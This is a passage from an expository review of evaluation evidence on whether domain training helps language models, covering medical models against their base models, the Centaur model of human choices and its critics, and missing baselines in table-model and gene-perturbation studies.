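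The differences between prompts can look trivial. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the study, prints the prompts that worked best for Clinical Camel and Llama-2-70B on one MMLU subject. Apart from the solved examples, they differ mainly in the punctuation around the words "Question" and "Answer".

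BioMistral was the only model to win more often than it lost both with and without solved examples, but its results complicate the method. With examples, its six wins became ties when Mistral received the same prompt. BioMistral's own prompt had not changed, so Mistral must have done better with it than with the one the search had picked. The search tried only 11 layouts for Mistral, and BioMistral's recommended layout may not have been among them. Selecting prompts separately is fair only if the search is good enough for both models. Testing each model with the other's best prompt would be an easy safeguard.

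Dropping the significance test made the medical models look even better. Without solved examples, their average win rate was 9.4% with separate prompts and the test, and 70.5% with a shared prompt and no test. For the six models whose results are listed both ways, the shared prompt alone raised wins from 5 to 29 out of 78. Much of the remaining rise came from counting every small lead as a win, which would give two equally good models about half the wins each.

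### Losses that came from the form of the answer

In these tests, the models wrote their answers freely, and a program looked for an exact match with one of the options. An answer that matched several options counted as wrong. When Jeong and colleagues instead took the most probable answer letter as the model's choice, the medical models' losses with three solved examples in the prompt fell from 34 to 13, while their wins barely changed, from 11 to 10. Most of the losses therefore seem to reflect trouble giving a valid answer. Overall, medical training appears to have made little measurable difference in these pairs, for better or worse.

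BioMedGPT-LM shows this most clearly. Its developers took Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was already instruction-tuned, and trained it further on PubMed articles. Without solved examples in the prompt, BioMedGPT-LM scored lower than Llama-2-7B-Chat on 11 of 13 datasets when it wrote freely, but on only one when it was limited to the answer letters. The further training seems to have damaged its ability to answer prompts much more than its medical knowledge, as training on raw text did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

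### Clinical notes and fine-tuning

Exam questions are a poor guide to hospital work, so Jeong and colleagues added eight datasets based on clinical notes in the extended study, along with three more medical models, all from the Med42 series. The tasks include working out what an abbreviation in a note stands for and whether a patient has asthma or diabetes. With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical models won 8 of 30 comparisons, tied in 5 and lost 17. These comparisons cover only three datasets, because the notes in the other five were too long for a prompt with several examples. Without examples, the medical models won 21 of 75 comparisons, tied in 27 and lost 27.

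The researchers also fine-tuned both models in each pair on each dataset's training questions, except where a dataset had too few. After this, the medical models won 14 of 26 comparisons on exam-style questions and lost none, although their average lead was only 1.6 points. On clinical notes, they won 5 of 75 comparisons, tied 68 and lost 2.

The exam result is the best evidence in either study that these models learned something from medical text, because both models in each pair were fine-tuned on the same questions. Meditron-7B, for example, did worse than the model it came from on 10 of 13 datasets when prompted with three examples, but better on three of four after fine-tuning. However, one of the four datasets, PubMedQA, asks about PubMed abstracts, and most of the medical models had trained on PubMed. Some may therefore have already seen the abstracts it asks about, which could have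 given them an advantage.

### Clinical Camel's general conversations

Jeong and colleagues write that the models in each pair differ only in medical training, but their own list of training data contradicts this. Clinical Camel is Llama-2-70B trained on 20,000 PubMed articles, 4,000 MedQA questions and ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT. Llama-2-70B had no instruction tuning, so Clinical Camel could beat it by having learned to answer requests. Med42-v1-70B has the same problem, because it was also built from Llama-2-70B and trained partly on general conversations and material from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

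These two of the ten models account for 13 of the 21 wins on clinical notes without solved examples. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overestimated the improvement, since an untuned Llama-2-70B may not reliably give a proper answer without examples.

Clinical Camel's other results fit this explanation. Without examples, it won on seven of the eight clinical-note datasets, including at least two of the three that the researchers also tested with examples. With examples, it won on none of those three and lost on two. After fine-tuning, it tied with Llama-2-70B on all ten datasets in the comparison.

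Med42-v1-70B still won on two of the three datasets when the prompt contained examples, so its lead did not depend entirely on Llama-2-70B's failure to answer properly. But it too tied on every clinical-note dataset after fine-tuning. Its successor, Med42-v2-70B, was trained on a similar mixture but from an instruction-tuned Llama 3. Without examples, it won on only one clinical-note dataset, compared with six for Med42-v1-70B. Llama 3's instruction tuning could explain the drop, but Llama 3 probably also had more medical knowledge than Llama 2 to begin with.

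Neither study separates the effect of conversation training from that of medical training. Doing so for Clinical Camel would require comparing it with a copy of Llama-2-70B trained only on the ShareGPT conversations. Meta's instruction-tuned version, Llama-2-70B-Chat, would have been a rough substitute, but the researchers did not test it. For models trained only on raw articles, such as Meditron, the matching control is a copy of the base model trained on raw text from another field, a control that Gururangan and colleagues used for RoBERTa.

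### MedGemma and other newer pairs

Three studies from 2026 compare newer medical models with their starting models, and the results look better for medical training. All three cover MedGemma and its starting model, Gemma 3.

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 sets of medical tasks and ranked them by weighted win rate, a measure of how often a model beats the others. The researchers used the same prompt for all models on each benchmark, but they wrote a lenient grading program after finding that medical models in particular tended to ignore instructions about answer format.

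*Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases* (Yang, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents ClinMM-Bench, a benchmark built from 1,089 published case reports. A model receives each patient's history, test results and images in stages and revises its diagnosis as it goes. Two language models grade the diagnosis from 0 for wrong to 2 for completely correct.

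The third study, *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), used four sets of exam-style questions as well as HealthBench, in which a language model grades answers to health conversations against criteria written by doctors.

| Measure | Size | Gemma 3 | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medmarks, win rate on closed-ended tasks | 4B | 32.1% | 37.8% |
| Medmarks, win rate on closed-ended tasks | 27B | 46.1% | 50.2% |
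| ClinMM-Bench, diagnosis score out of 2 | 4B | 0.435 | 0.485 |
| ClinMM-Bench, diagnosis score out of 2 | 27B | 0.591 | 0.606 |
| Average accuracy on four exam-style sets | 27B | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| HealthBench | 27B | 55.4% | 54.8% |

MedGemma leads by 7.3 points on the exam-style questions, far more than the 1.6 points that the older medical models gained on average after fine-tuning. However, MedGemma's training included medical exam questions, so its lead reflects both medical knowledge and practice with such questions. Practice made a large difference to another MedGemma model in Wang and Heckel's experiment.

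On the case reports, the benefit was clearer in the smaller model, whose score rose by 0.050, compared with 0.015 for the larger one. Yang and colleagues conclude that medical training can help smaller models but doesn't uniformly help larger ones. The smaller model's gain came only from partial credit, since both 4B models got 2.48% of cases (about 27) completely right. The largest improvements were in kidney disease (0.241) and emergency medicine (0.174), which had only 29 and 23 cases. At 27B, MedGemma had no advantage in radiology, which supplied 62% of the cases.

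*Medmarks* also reports a gain for AntAngelMed, a 100-billion-parameter medical model made from the general model Ling Flash 2.0, but its figures are inconsistent. The win rate rises from 51.7% to 55.2% in the text, but only from 48.7% to 48.9% in a table.

Baichuan-M2, a medical model made from Qwen 2.5 32B, did better than Qwen 2.5, 55.2% to 50.0%, but the comparison is confounded because Baichuan-M2 reasons at length before it answers and Qwen 2.5 does not. Warner and colleagues point this out, and they found elsewhere in their tests that training a model to reason usually raises its medical scores. They also compared Baichuan-M2 with Qwen3 30B-A3B, a general reasoning model of similar size, which was slightly ahead on closed-ended tasks, 55.9% to 55.2%.

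Its successor, Baichuan-M3, allows a better comparison because its starting model, Qwen3 235B-A22B Thinking, is also a reasoning model. On closed-ended tasks, the medical model scored slightly lower than its starting model, 59.8% to 60.3%. On open-ended tasks, where language models graded the answers, it scored higher, 56.8% to 51.6%.

### One medical corpus, six starting models

Each developer uses different data, so comparing released models can't show how much a gain depends on the starting model. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues trained six instruction-tuned models on the same 534,000 medical questions and answers, with questions taken from existing medical datasets, clinical guidelines and invented patient cases. Five of the starting models are fully open, meaning their developers released the training data and code as well as the weights. The sixth is Gemma 3 27B, included for comparison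 with MedGemma.

The table shows each model's gain over its starting model in percentage points. On the exam-style questions, strict scoring counts only an answer letter in a set position, while lenient scoring also counts other clear answers.

| Starting model | Exams, strict | Exams, lenient | HealthBench | HealthBench, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | +5.28 | +4.86 | +10.0 | +4.6 |
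| OLMo-2-32B | +4.92 | +1.66 | +15.0 | +9.1 |
| EuroLLM-22B | +0.17 | +0.11 | +3.5 | −3.3 |
| Apertus-8B | +3.32 | +3.20 | +16.1 | +6.1 |
| EuroLLM-9B | −0.15 | +1.70 | +15.3 | +8.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

The same medical data added about 5 points to Apertus-70B's exam average and almost nothing to Gemma's. Someone who tested only one starting model could have concluded either that the data helped or that it made little difference, depending on the model. On HealthBench, the three models that began below 30% gained 15 to 16 points, while Gemma, which began at 55.4%, gained less than one.

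Answer format explains most of OLMo's exam gain. The strict program failed to read 6.4% of the model's answers before the medical training and 0.6% afterwards. The two Apertus models keep much more of their gains under the lenient count.

The gains also depend on training with questions from the same exams. The medical data included training questions from three of the four exam-style sets used in the test. Removing the group of existing datasets that contained these questions cut the gain by about two-thirds, from 5.3 to 1.9 points for Apertus-70B and from 3.3 to 1.1 for Apertus-8B. Removing another part of the data shortened the training even more but reduced the gain by only about one point, so the shorter training is not the main reason for the drop.

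The fourth set, MedXpertQA, supplied no training questions, so it is a better test of what carried over. Apertus-70B rose from 13.0% to 17.3% on this set, or to 16.0% when trained without the existing datasets. The improvement therefore went beyond practice with the same exams, although it could reflect better reasoning as well as medical knowledge.

### Longer answers

All six models wrote longer answers after the training. For Apertus-70B, the average HealthBench answer grew from 3,250 to 5,061 characters. A longer answer has more chances to meet a doctor's criteria, so length alone can raise the score.

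Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues applied a correction from OpenAI's evaluation code:

adjusted score = score − 1.47 × (length − 2,000) / 500

with length in characters. The original Apertus-70B loses 3.7 points this way and the medical version 9.0, which reduces the gain from 10.0 points to 4.6. Four of the six models keep a statistically significant gain after the correction. EuroLLM-22B and Gemma end up significantly worse than before the training. MedGemma changes in the opposite direction, because its answers are shorter than Gemma's. It trails Gemma by 0.6 points before the correction and leads by 0.8 afterwards.

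The correction is crude because it penalises a useful warning as much as padding. Most of the raw gain was on criteria about completeness, and some of the extra text presumably contained what the doctors wanted. The adjusted figures are therefore more useful as a check on how fragile the gains are than as estimates of their true size.

Another check compares answers of similar length instead of applying a fixed penalty. The researchers had language models judge pairs of answers to 516 difficult cases written by clinicians. One judge preferred the medical version of Apertus-70B to the original 89.1% of the time, counting ties as half, and 85.8% of the time when the two answers were of similar length. For Gemma, the rates were 73.1% and 69.8%, so length explains little of the preference in these two models. The rate fell further for Apertus-8B, from 75.3% to 59.5%, and for EuroLLM-22B, from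 59.0% to 45.5%, but each of these lower rates is based on fewer than 50 pairs.

### The same teacher without the medicine

Equal length doesn't remove the teacher's influence. The teacher, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, wrote every answer in the MeditronFO training data. It scored 59.9% on HealthBench with the same grader, higher than any of the six starting models. Each of those models could have improved by copying how the teacher organises an answer and what it tends to mention, and might have learned these habits equally well from answers about law or car repair.

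The control would use the same teacher and training settings with non-medical questions, much as the preference-tuning study compared one teacher's summaries of news and Reddit posts. *MeditronFO* doesn't include this control. Its other experiments remove parts of the medical data or change the teacher, so every version still learns from a strong model's answers to medical questions. The extended study by Jeong and colleagues, *Medmarks* and ClinMM-Bench also lack it, since they mainly compare models that others had already released.

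One of the MeditronFO experiments suggests that the missing arm could matter. The researchers trained Apertus-8B on only the existing question sets, using about a third of the data and fewer than a quarter of the updates in the full training. It scored 41.5% on HealthBench, compared with 42.1% after the full training and 26.0% for the original model. Apertus-70B trained on only those question sets scored 49.1%, compared with 49.3% with all the data. Apertus-8B still scored 40.7% when trained on everything except those question sets.

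Almost any part of the medical material was therefore enough to produce most of the HealthBench gain. This could be because the model mainly learned the teacher's way of answering, or because it needed only a modest amount of medical training.

The training would take little compute. Apertus-8B needed 51 minutes on eight graphics processors. Most of the extra work would be choosing the non-medical questions and having the teacher answer them.

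A non-medical arm might also avoid a side effect of the medical training, which made the models worse at following precise instructions, such as limits on length or format. On a test of this skill, Apertus-70B fell from 63.4% to 42.9% and Apertus-8B from 70.1% to 38.6%. Switching to a different teacher model, Qwen3.8-27B, recovered about a third of the loss, so the style of the teacher's answers was partly responsible.

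### What a medical model can still offer

A hospital may want a medical model regardless of where its skill comes from. Jeong and colleagues name three obstacles to using leading commercial models in clinical work: patient privacy, high access fees and a lack of openness about how the models work. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send records to an outside company. A general open model has the same advantage, but the hospital may only be able to run a small one, and ClinMM-Bench suggests that small models have the most to gain from medical training.

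A specialised model can also outperform much larger general ones. In *Medmarks*, the 32-billion-parameter Baichuan-M2 did better than MiniMax M2 (230 billion parameters) and GLM-4.5 Air (106 billion). Such a lead may not last. Jeong and colleagues note that the general Llama-3-8B had overtaken Meditron-70B, a medical model almost nine times its size, on a public medical leaderboard.

Medical training can also lower running costs. Warner and colleagues found Baichuan-M3 noticeably cheaper to run than its starting model, which generated far more text when reasoning. They also estimated that the best general open model in their tests cost more per question than the cheapest commercial models.

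Openness matters for safety as well as cost. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues argue that nobody can fully audit a medical model without its training data, which could contain errors or deliberate falsehoods. Their models built on fully open starting models allow such an audit, although they say the models are not intended for clinical use. This argument for open training holds even if general data would have raised the scores just as much.

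Open-ended tasks provide the strongest evidence that exam scores can understate the effects of medical training. Jeong and colleagues tested only questions with fixed answers and acknowledge that medical models might do better on other tasks. The MeditronFO training barely changed Gemma's exam average, but on the clinicians' cases, a majority of three judges preferred the retrained model's answers to the original's 71.0% of the time. The judges also preferred MedGemma to Gemma 64.9% of the time, although the two score almost the same on HealthBench.

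Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues checked these judges, which were language models, against practising clinicians. On 576 pairs of answers where the clinicians who compared them were unanimous, the judges' majority verdict matched theirs 74.8% of the time. Almost none of the answers in that check came from the MeditronFO models, so it is less certain that clinicians would share the judges' preference for those models.

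## Centaur, a model trained to predict human choices

Centaur has to predict what people will choose, including when they choose badly, whereas a medical model has to give correct answers. Binz, Akata and colleagues made it by training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on records of psychological experiments, as they describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. Unlike the medical studies, theirs compares the model with versions of Llama 3.1 70B that other developers had tuned for unrelated purposes.

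### Ten million choices written as text

The training dataset, Psych-101, covers 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made about 10.7 million choices. Binz and colleagues rewrote each person's whole session as text. In one experiment, people repeatedly choose between two slot machines, B and C. The text lists each key press with its result, such as pressing C and losing 8 points. In other experiments, people choose between lotteries, remember letters or forecast the weather from tarot cards.

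The researchers trained Centaur using LoRA at rank 8, as in the Alpaca control for Tabula-8B. They made a single pass through the data and trained the model to predict only people's choices, not the surrounding text. They used 90% of the participants in each experiment for training and the other 10% for testing.

The score is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice a person made. Lower is better, and guessing between two options scores 0.69 (−ln 0.5). On the new participants, Centaur averaged 0.44 and the untuned Llama 0.58, which correspond to typical probabilities of 64% and 56%.

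This score penalizes overconfidence heavily. If people choose slot machine B 70% of the time, a model that gives B a probability of 70% scores 0.61, while a model that gives B 99% scores 1.39. The second score is twice as bad as guessing, even though the model correctly identifies the more popular machine.

### New participants, new tasks and brain scans

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on experiments that were not in Psych-101. One was a new version of the two-step task. In the standard version, a player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then asks one of two aliens there for treasure. Each alien's chance of giving treasure changes slowly. The new version has the same structure but a story about magic carpets. Another added a third option to a task that has two options in Psych-101.

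| Test | Centaur | Untuned Llama | Specialist cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Two-step task with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Known task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none tested |

The cognitive models are formulas that psychologists use to describe behaviour in particular tasks. For the new tasks, the researchers fitted the formulas to the most similar experiment in Psych-101, which may explain the poor score of 0.98. This seems to have mattered little on the magic carpet task. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) used a formula fitted to other players of the same task, and it scored 0.59, still well behind Centaur.

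Centaur also outperformed Llama on six other new tasks, though the difference was not statistically significant on one of them, which involved a long sequence of decisions.

For the claim about brain data, Binz and colleagues used scans of 94 people doing the two-step task. They recorded Centaur's internal activity around each choice and fitted a linear formula to predict activity in each brain region from it. Centaur's internal activity gave better predictions than Llama's. On scans of five people reading unrelated sentences, the average improvement in correlation was only 0.007, and it was not significant in any layer of the model. Binz and colleagues say this second test was mainly meant to check that the training had done no harm.

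### What the baselines support

Centaur beat the cognitive models in all but one experiment. This supports the claim that it predicts choices better than they do, but some of them were weak baselines. For six types of task, including remembering digits, the "cognitive model" was a table of how often people gave each response when a particular response was correct. Centaur's researchers also used one set of parameters for all participants. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) points out that this puts the cognitive models at a disadvantage, because psychologists typically fit them to each participant separately.

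Centaur's wins over the cognitive models also don't show that psychological data improved Llama, because the untuned Llama beat the cognitive model on 24 of the 32 types of task that had one. The scores are in *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the study.

The comparison with the untuned Llama is better evidence. Training on Psych-101 improved the score in every experiment, so it taught the model something useful for this test. Part of the improvement could still come from learning the answer format. Namazova and colleagues, who followed the original scoring method, calculated each probability over everything the model could write next, not just the permitted keys. If Llama gave 10% of its probability to other text, that alone would worsen its score by about 0.11, which is most of the 0.14 gap.

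Llama probably lost much less than that, because a transcript repeats the format many times. On one task, which required people to press a key or hold back, the untuned Llama scored 0.006, which means it gave the actual response a probability above 99% and left almost none for invalid answers. The format may have hurt it more on other tasks, but the untuned Llama seems to have been at much less of a disadvantage here than Llama 3-8B was on tables.

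The comparison closest to a general-instruction control is in the paper's extended data. To test whether any fine-tuning makes a model better at predicting people, Binz and colleagues evaluated three tuned versions of Llama: Nemotron, tuned to follow instructions; Reflection, tuned for reasoning; and Hermes, tuned for several purposes, including role-play and long conversations. None predicted choices better than the untuned Llama. The paper charts their scores without giving the numbers, but since Llama averaged 0.58, the others must have scored about 0.58 or worse.

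The control's share of the gain is therefore zero or negative for Centaur, compared with 69% for Tabula-8B on ordinary classification. This supports the claim that these three kinds of tuning can't replace training on Psych-101, but it does not show that the improvement came from knowledge of human psychology.

Instruction tuning teaches a model to give good answers, so it may push the probability the model assigns to the best option towards 100%. People often choose something else, and the tuned model would then score badly even if it had identified the most popular choice. A simple correction would replace each probability p with one proportional to p^(1/T), using the value of T that works best on the training participants. A T above 1 makes the predictions less extreme. Binz and colleagues don't report this correction for the three models, so overconfidence could be making their scores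 understate how well they predict choices.

None of the three models had been trained on transcripts of experiments either. Centaur had, so it could have learned how such transcripts usually continue, whether or not people made the choices. Namazova and colleagues found a hint of this. They used a simple learning formula instead of people to generate choices between two slot machines, and Centaur predicted these choices better than an instruction-tuned Llama did. The instruction-tuned model's overconfidence might also explain that result. A stricter control would train Llama on the same experiments but replace people's choices with those of simple computer programs.

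### Past choices as a shortcut

When Centaur predicts a choice, its prompt contains all of that person's earlier choices. People often repeat their earlier choices, so a model can score well without using much of the information about the task.

Namazova and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines that swap their chances of paying out halfway through. A rule that repeats the last choice correctly predicts most choices of a person who adapts to the swap, and fails mainly when that person switches machines. But when the rule generates the choices itself, it tends to stay with the machine that no longer pays.

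In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu examined how far Centaur relies on such patterns by separating information about the task from the history of choices. Centaur still beat the cognitive models when its prompt contained no psychological task, but when the choice history was missing, it did worse than them on other tasks. They conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from the order of people's choices.

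Binz and colleagues' own analysis supports the same conclusion. For two tasks, one on lotteries and one on taking money now or later, they estimated the best score possible when each question is considered separately. Centaur exceeded this estimate, and they attribute that to patterns in the earlier choices. When they gave Centaur each question by itself, it only matched the cognitive models. It had led those models by about 0.23 on both tasks in the ordinary test, so its whole lead depended on seeing the earlier choices.

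Using the history can be legitimate, because someone's earlier choices reveal whether they like risk or dislike waiting, and a good psychologist would use that information too. The cognitive models could not use it because they had the same parameters for everyone. The untuned Llama was given the same history as Centaur and scored 0.53 and 0.73 on the two tasks, compared with 0.43 for Centaur on both. Access to the history therefore weakens the comparison with the cognitive models far more than the comparison with Llama.

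#### When Centaur makes its own choices

A tester can check whether a model has learned to do more than repeat earlier choices by having it play the task itself, with its own choices added to the prompt instead of a person's. Binz and colleagues did this with a two-machine task that is also in Psych-101. Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1, close to the human average of 52.8, and explored uncertain options about as much as people did.

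Namazova and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion on the same task. People explore more when they have more turns left, because they have time to use what they learn. They did not find this effect in Centaur's choices, nor a human-like rise in good choices over time. The two groups measured different things, and a model can earn a human-like total while playing differently from people.

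Namazova and colleagues also had Centaur play the game in which the machines swap. In some runs, it never changed its choice after the swap. The instruction-tuned Llama was worse at predicting the next choice, but it adapted more like the formula the researchers used as their standard. The prediction score alone would not have shown that the general model was the better imitator here.

Their third task was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a player must discover a hidden sorting rule and notice when it changes. A formula with four parameters both predicted and imitated people better than Centaur did. The formula had an advantage, though, because the researchers fitted it to 80% of the people in the same experiment, while Centaur had never trained on the task, which is not in Psych-101.

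### Tests with missing or false instructions

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, a commentary in the 2026 volume of *National Science Open*, Liu and Ding (2025) changed the prompt more drastically. They used the four tasks on which Centaur outperformed the cognitive models by the widest margins. One is to decide which trees to plant in two gardens, based on how leafy and branchy each tree is.

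A normal prompt has two parts: the instructions for the task and a record of what happened on each turn. Liu and Ding tested three altered prompts:

| Prompt | Ahead of the cognitive models | Ahead of the untuned Llama |
|---|---|---|
| No instructions, full record of the turns | 4 of 4 tasks | 2 of 4 |
| False instruction always to answer J, full record of the turns | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Only the key presses | 2 of 4 | not stated |

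Centaur did significantly better with the original prompt than with any altered one, so it did use the information missing from the altered prompts. Liu and Ding nevertheless conclude that it relies on superficial statistical cues and does not truly understand the instructions.

The leads over the cognitive models are weak evidence for that conclusion. In the preprint's figures, the untuned Llama also beat the cognitive models on all four tasks, by 0.32 to 0.63, so a model can apparently lose a lot of skill and still beat them. The comparison with Llama is more informative. On two of the four tasks, Centaur without any instructions still predicted people better than Llama did with the original prompt. On the other two, removing the instructions eliminated Centaur's lead.

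Removing the instructions also leaves much of the task description in place. The record of the garden task describes each tree, the person's decision and the points it earned or would have earned, so a reader could work out the aim from a few lines. The prompt with only key presses avoids this problem, and Centaur's two wins with it are the clearest evidence in the study that sequences of choices can be enough.

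The result with the false instruction is harder to interpret, because Binz and colleagues trained Centaur to predict what people do, not to obey orders. If a record shows that someone was told always to press J but kept pressing other keys, a model that understood the instruction perfectly might still sensibly predict that they will keep ignoring it.

#### Information in the prompt and material in the training

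Liu and Ding removed information from the prompt of an already trained model, which tests what the model uses to make a prediction. A general-instruction control changes the training instead, so it tests where an ability came from.

The two tests can give opposite results for the same model. If Centaur predicted every choice from earlier key presses without using the task, it might still have learned from Psych-101 how often people repeat a choice or switch, which general instructions might never have taught it. The improvement would then be due entirely to the psychological data. Another model might use every word of the instructions but have learned to do so entirely from general training. Liu and Ding's results therefore count against the claim that Centaur understands tasks, but not against the claim that Psych-101 made it a better predictor.

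### General models on the two-step task

Da Pelo and colleagues asked whether other language models could match Centaur without training on Psych-101. Using their framework, LAPITHS, they tested five general models on the two-step task. A system looked up relevant text in a file and added it to the prompt.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o | 0.55 |
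| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.58 |
| Cognitive model | 0.61 |
| Untuned Llama 3.1 | 0.63 |
| Guessing | 0.69 |

All five general models came closer to Centaur than the untuned Llama had. Da Pelo and colleagues found no significant difference between Centaur and Llama 4 Maverick (p = 0.095) and argue that Centaur's success is not unique.

The file explains much of this result. It listed which aliens would give treasure on each turn, and the models were instructed to base their choices on that list. Human players choose without knowing the result. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed the current turn's rewards from the file, Llama 4 Maverick's score worsened to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, barely better than guessing. They acknowledge that the good scores depended heavily on the information in the file. The study therefore doesn't show that a description of the task is enough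 for a general model to match Centaur.

The test was also narrow, covering one task and 300 decisions, compared with 9,702 in the original test. With so few decisions, a real gap of 0.03 can easily fail to reach significance. Da Pelo and colleagues also couldn't read the probabilities directly for every model, so they asked each question 150 times and counted how often the answer matched the person's choice. They advise against treating the scores as strictly comparable with Centaur's. None of the five models is a version of Llama 3.1 70B, so even a tie would not have shown what training on Psych-101 contributed.

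They also asked three of the models to write out the predicted brain activity in 14 regions after each decision. The answers correlated strongly with real scans, at 0.93 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, the prompt contained an example of typical activity across those regions, and a model could score well by repeating it. The researchers take the result as a warning that high correlations can be easy to obtain. That is true of their measure, which compares regions with one another. Binz and colleagues instead tested whether a model could predict how activity in each region changed from moment to moment. Repeating a fixed pattern would not help a model predict those changes.

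### Predicting behaviour and explaining the mind

Centaur's scores are good evidence that it predicts choices well, at least when it can see a person's earlier choices. Predicting well doesn't show that it is a model of the mind, because many mechanisms can produce the same choices. Da Pelo and colleagues compare this to an aeroplane, which flies without working like a bird.

In the preprint, Binz and colleagues make the stronger claim using criteria that the psychologist Allen Newell proposed for a theory of cognition. They judge that Centaur meets nine of the twelve, including learning from its environment and being realisable in a brain, and fails two, development and evolution. They mark self-awareness as uncertain. Some of the nine don't depend on psychological training. Centaur can use language and has broad knowledge because Llama does, so an untuned Llama would meet those criteria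 too.

Critics judge Centaur by how closely its mechanisms resemble those of people. People can hold only about three or four items in working memory, while Centaur's training transcripts run to about 32,000 tokens, all of which remain available to it. Da Pelo and colleagues scored Centaur on how closely its mechanisms match theories of human learning, how many kinds of ability it covers and how well it reproduces human behaviour. They gave it 0.96 for behaviour but only 0.17 for mechanisms, and 0.42 overall. The overall score depends on giving mechanisms half the weight, and other reasonable weights produced totals between 0.32 and 0.51.

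*Centaur: A model without a theory*, another commentary, also objects that the model lacks basic human limits. It adds that even a model that behaved like a person in every test might offer no insight into why people behave as they do.

The Centaur researchers have said little in public about these criticisms. *Can AI really simulate human thinking?*, a Live Science news article, reports that they had not responded to its request for comment on Liu and Ding's findings by publication. Namazova and colleagues thank Binz for feedback on how to use and evaluate Centaur, but do not say whether he accepts their conclusions. The Live Science article also quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who took no part in either study. He thinks Liu and Ding have shifted the burden of proof but have not refuted the broader programme, since they tested only four tasks and Centaur still did best with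 the full prompt.

The original paper does separate prediction from theory in one respect. Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into a unified theory as the next step, and they show how a model that explains nothing by itself could help develop theories. In their example, people choose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model, read the transcripts and suggested that people count the positive ratings and use the best expert only to break a tie. Written as a formula, this strategy scored 181.7 on a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters, compared with 72.5 for Centaur (lower is better).

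The researchers then looked at the choices that Centaur predicted well and the formula did not. In those cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A new formula that blended the two rules scored 71.7, which was as good as Centaur's score, and anyone can see from the formula how people seem to weigh the ratings.

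## How often the deciding baseline is missing

Centaur's developers at least compared it with versions of Llama tuned for other purposes. Papers on table models seldom include such comparisons, judging by five that Gorla and Puduppully examined. None reports the majority-class baseline, and only one partly controls for instruction tuning. Research in cell biology, time-series forecasting and fluid simulation has had similar gaps. When later researchers ran the missing comparisons in those fields, the results often contradicted the original claims.

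### Five papers on table models

Gorla and Puduppully chose the five papers for their influence and range and describe no systematic search. One of the five is itself a survey, by Fang and colleagues. It recommends nine datasets for benchmarking, so the missing baseline there is evidence about the field's habits, not about any experiment. The other four each present a method:

- TabLLM classifies table rows from a few examples, tested on 12 datasets.
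- UniPredict is a version of GPT-2 trained on 169 Kaggle datasets.
- GTL trains language models on 972 datasets.
- CARTE represents table rows as graphs, tested on 51 datasets.

Four papers are too few to estimate a rate. Even if 40% of papers in the field reported the majority-class baseline, four drawn at random would all lack it about 13% of the time (0.6⁴).

The omission also matters more in some of these papers than in others. The problem is clearest in UniPredict, which reports only accuracy averaged over all its datasets and claims a 2.2-point lead over XGBoost. Readers can't tell whether both methods fall below the majority-class baseline on many of those datasets. TabLLM instead measures the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A model that gives every row the same answer scores 0.5 on this measure however unbalanced the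 data, so readers already know the baseline score. Of CARTE's 51 datasets, 40 involve predicting a number, so the most common answer means little as a baseline. CARTE also isn't built to follow written instructions, so a control for instruction tuning would serve little purpose.

The partial control is in GTL. On the same ranking measure, the untuned LLaMA-2 scored about 0.50, no better than chance, while instruction-tuned Phi-3 models scored 0.58 to 0.63 without GTL's table training. This suggests instruction tuning helps with tables, but LLaMA-2 and Phi-3 differ in much more than tuning.

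### Predicting how a cell responds to a gene change

The best-documented case outside language comes from cell biology. A gene's expression is roughly how actively a cell is using it, which biologists measure by counting RNA molecules. They can use CRISPR-based tools to turn a chosen gene up or down, then measure how the expression of thousands of other genes changes. There are too many combinations of genes to test them all this way, so several groups have built models to predict the results. Some, such as scGPT and scFoundation, are foundation models, which first learn from measurements of millions of cells.

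Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five foundation models and two other deep learning models with four deliberately simple baselines:

| Baseline | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| No change | The same expression as in untreated cells |
| Additive | The effect of gene A plus the effect of gene B |
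| Mean | The average expression over all gene changes in the training data |
| Linear model | The mean plus a correction calculated from ten numbers per gene |

They used the first two baselines for pairs of genes. In cells from one cancer cell line, other researchers had turned up 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the models on all the single genes and half the pairs, then had them predict expression for the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits. With expression on a logarithmic scale, the additive prediction is

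ŷ = y_A + y_B − y_0

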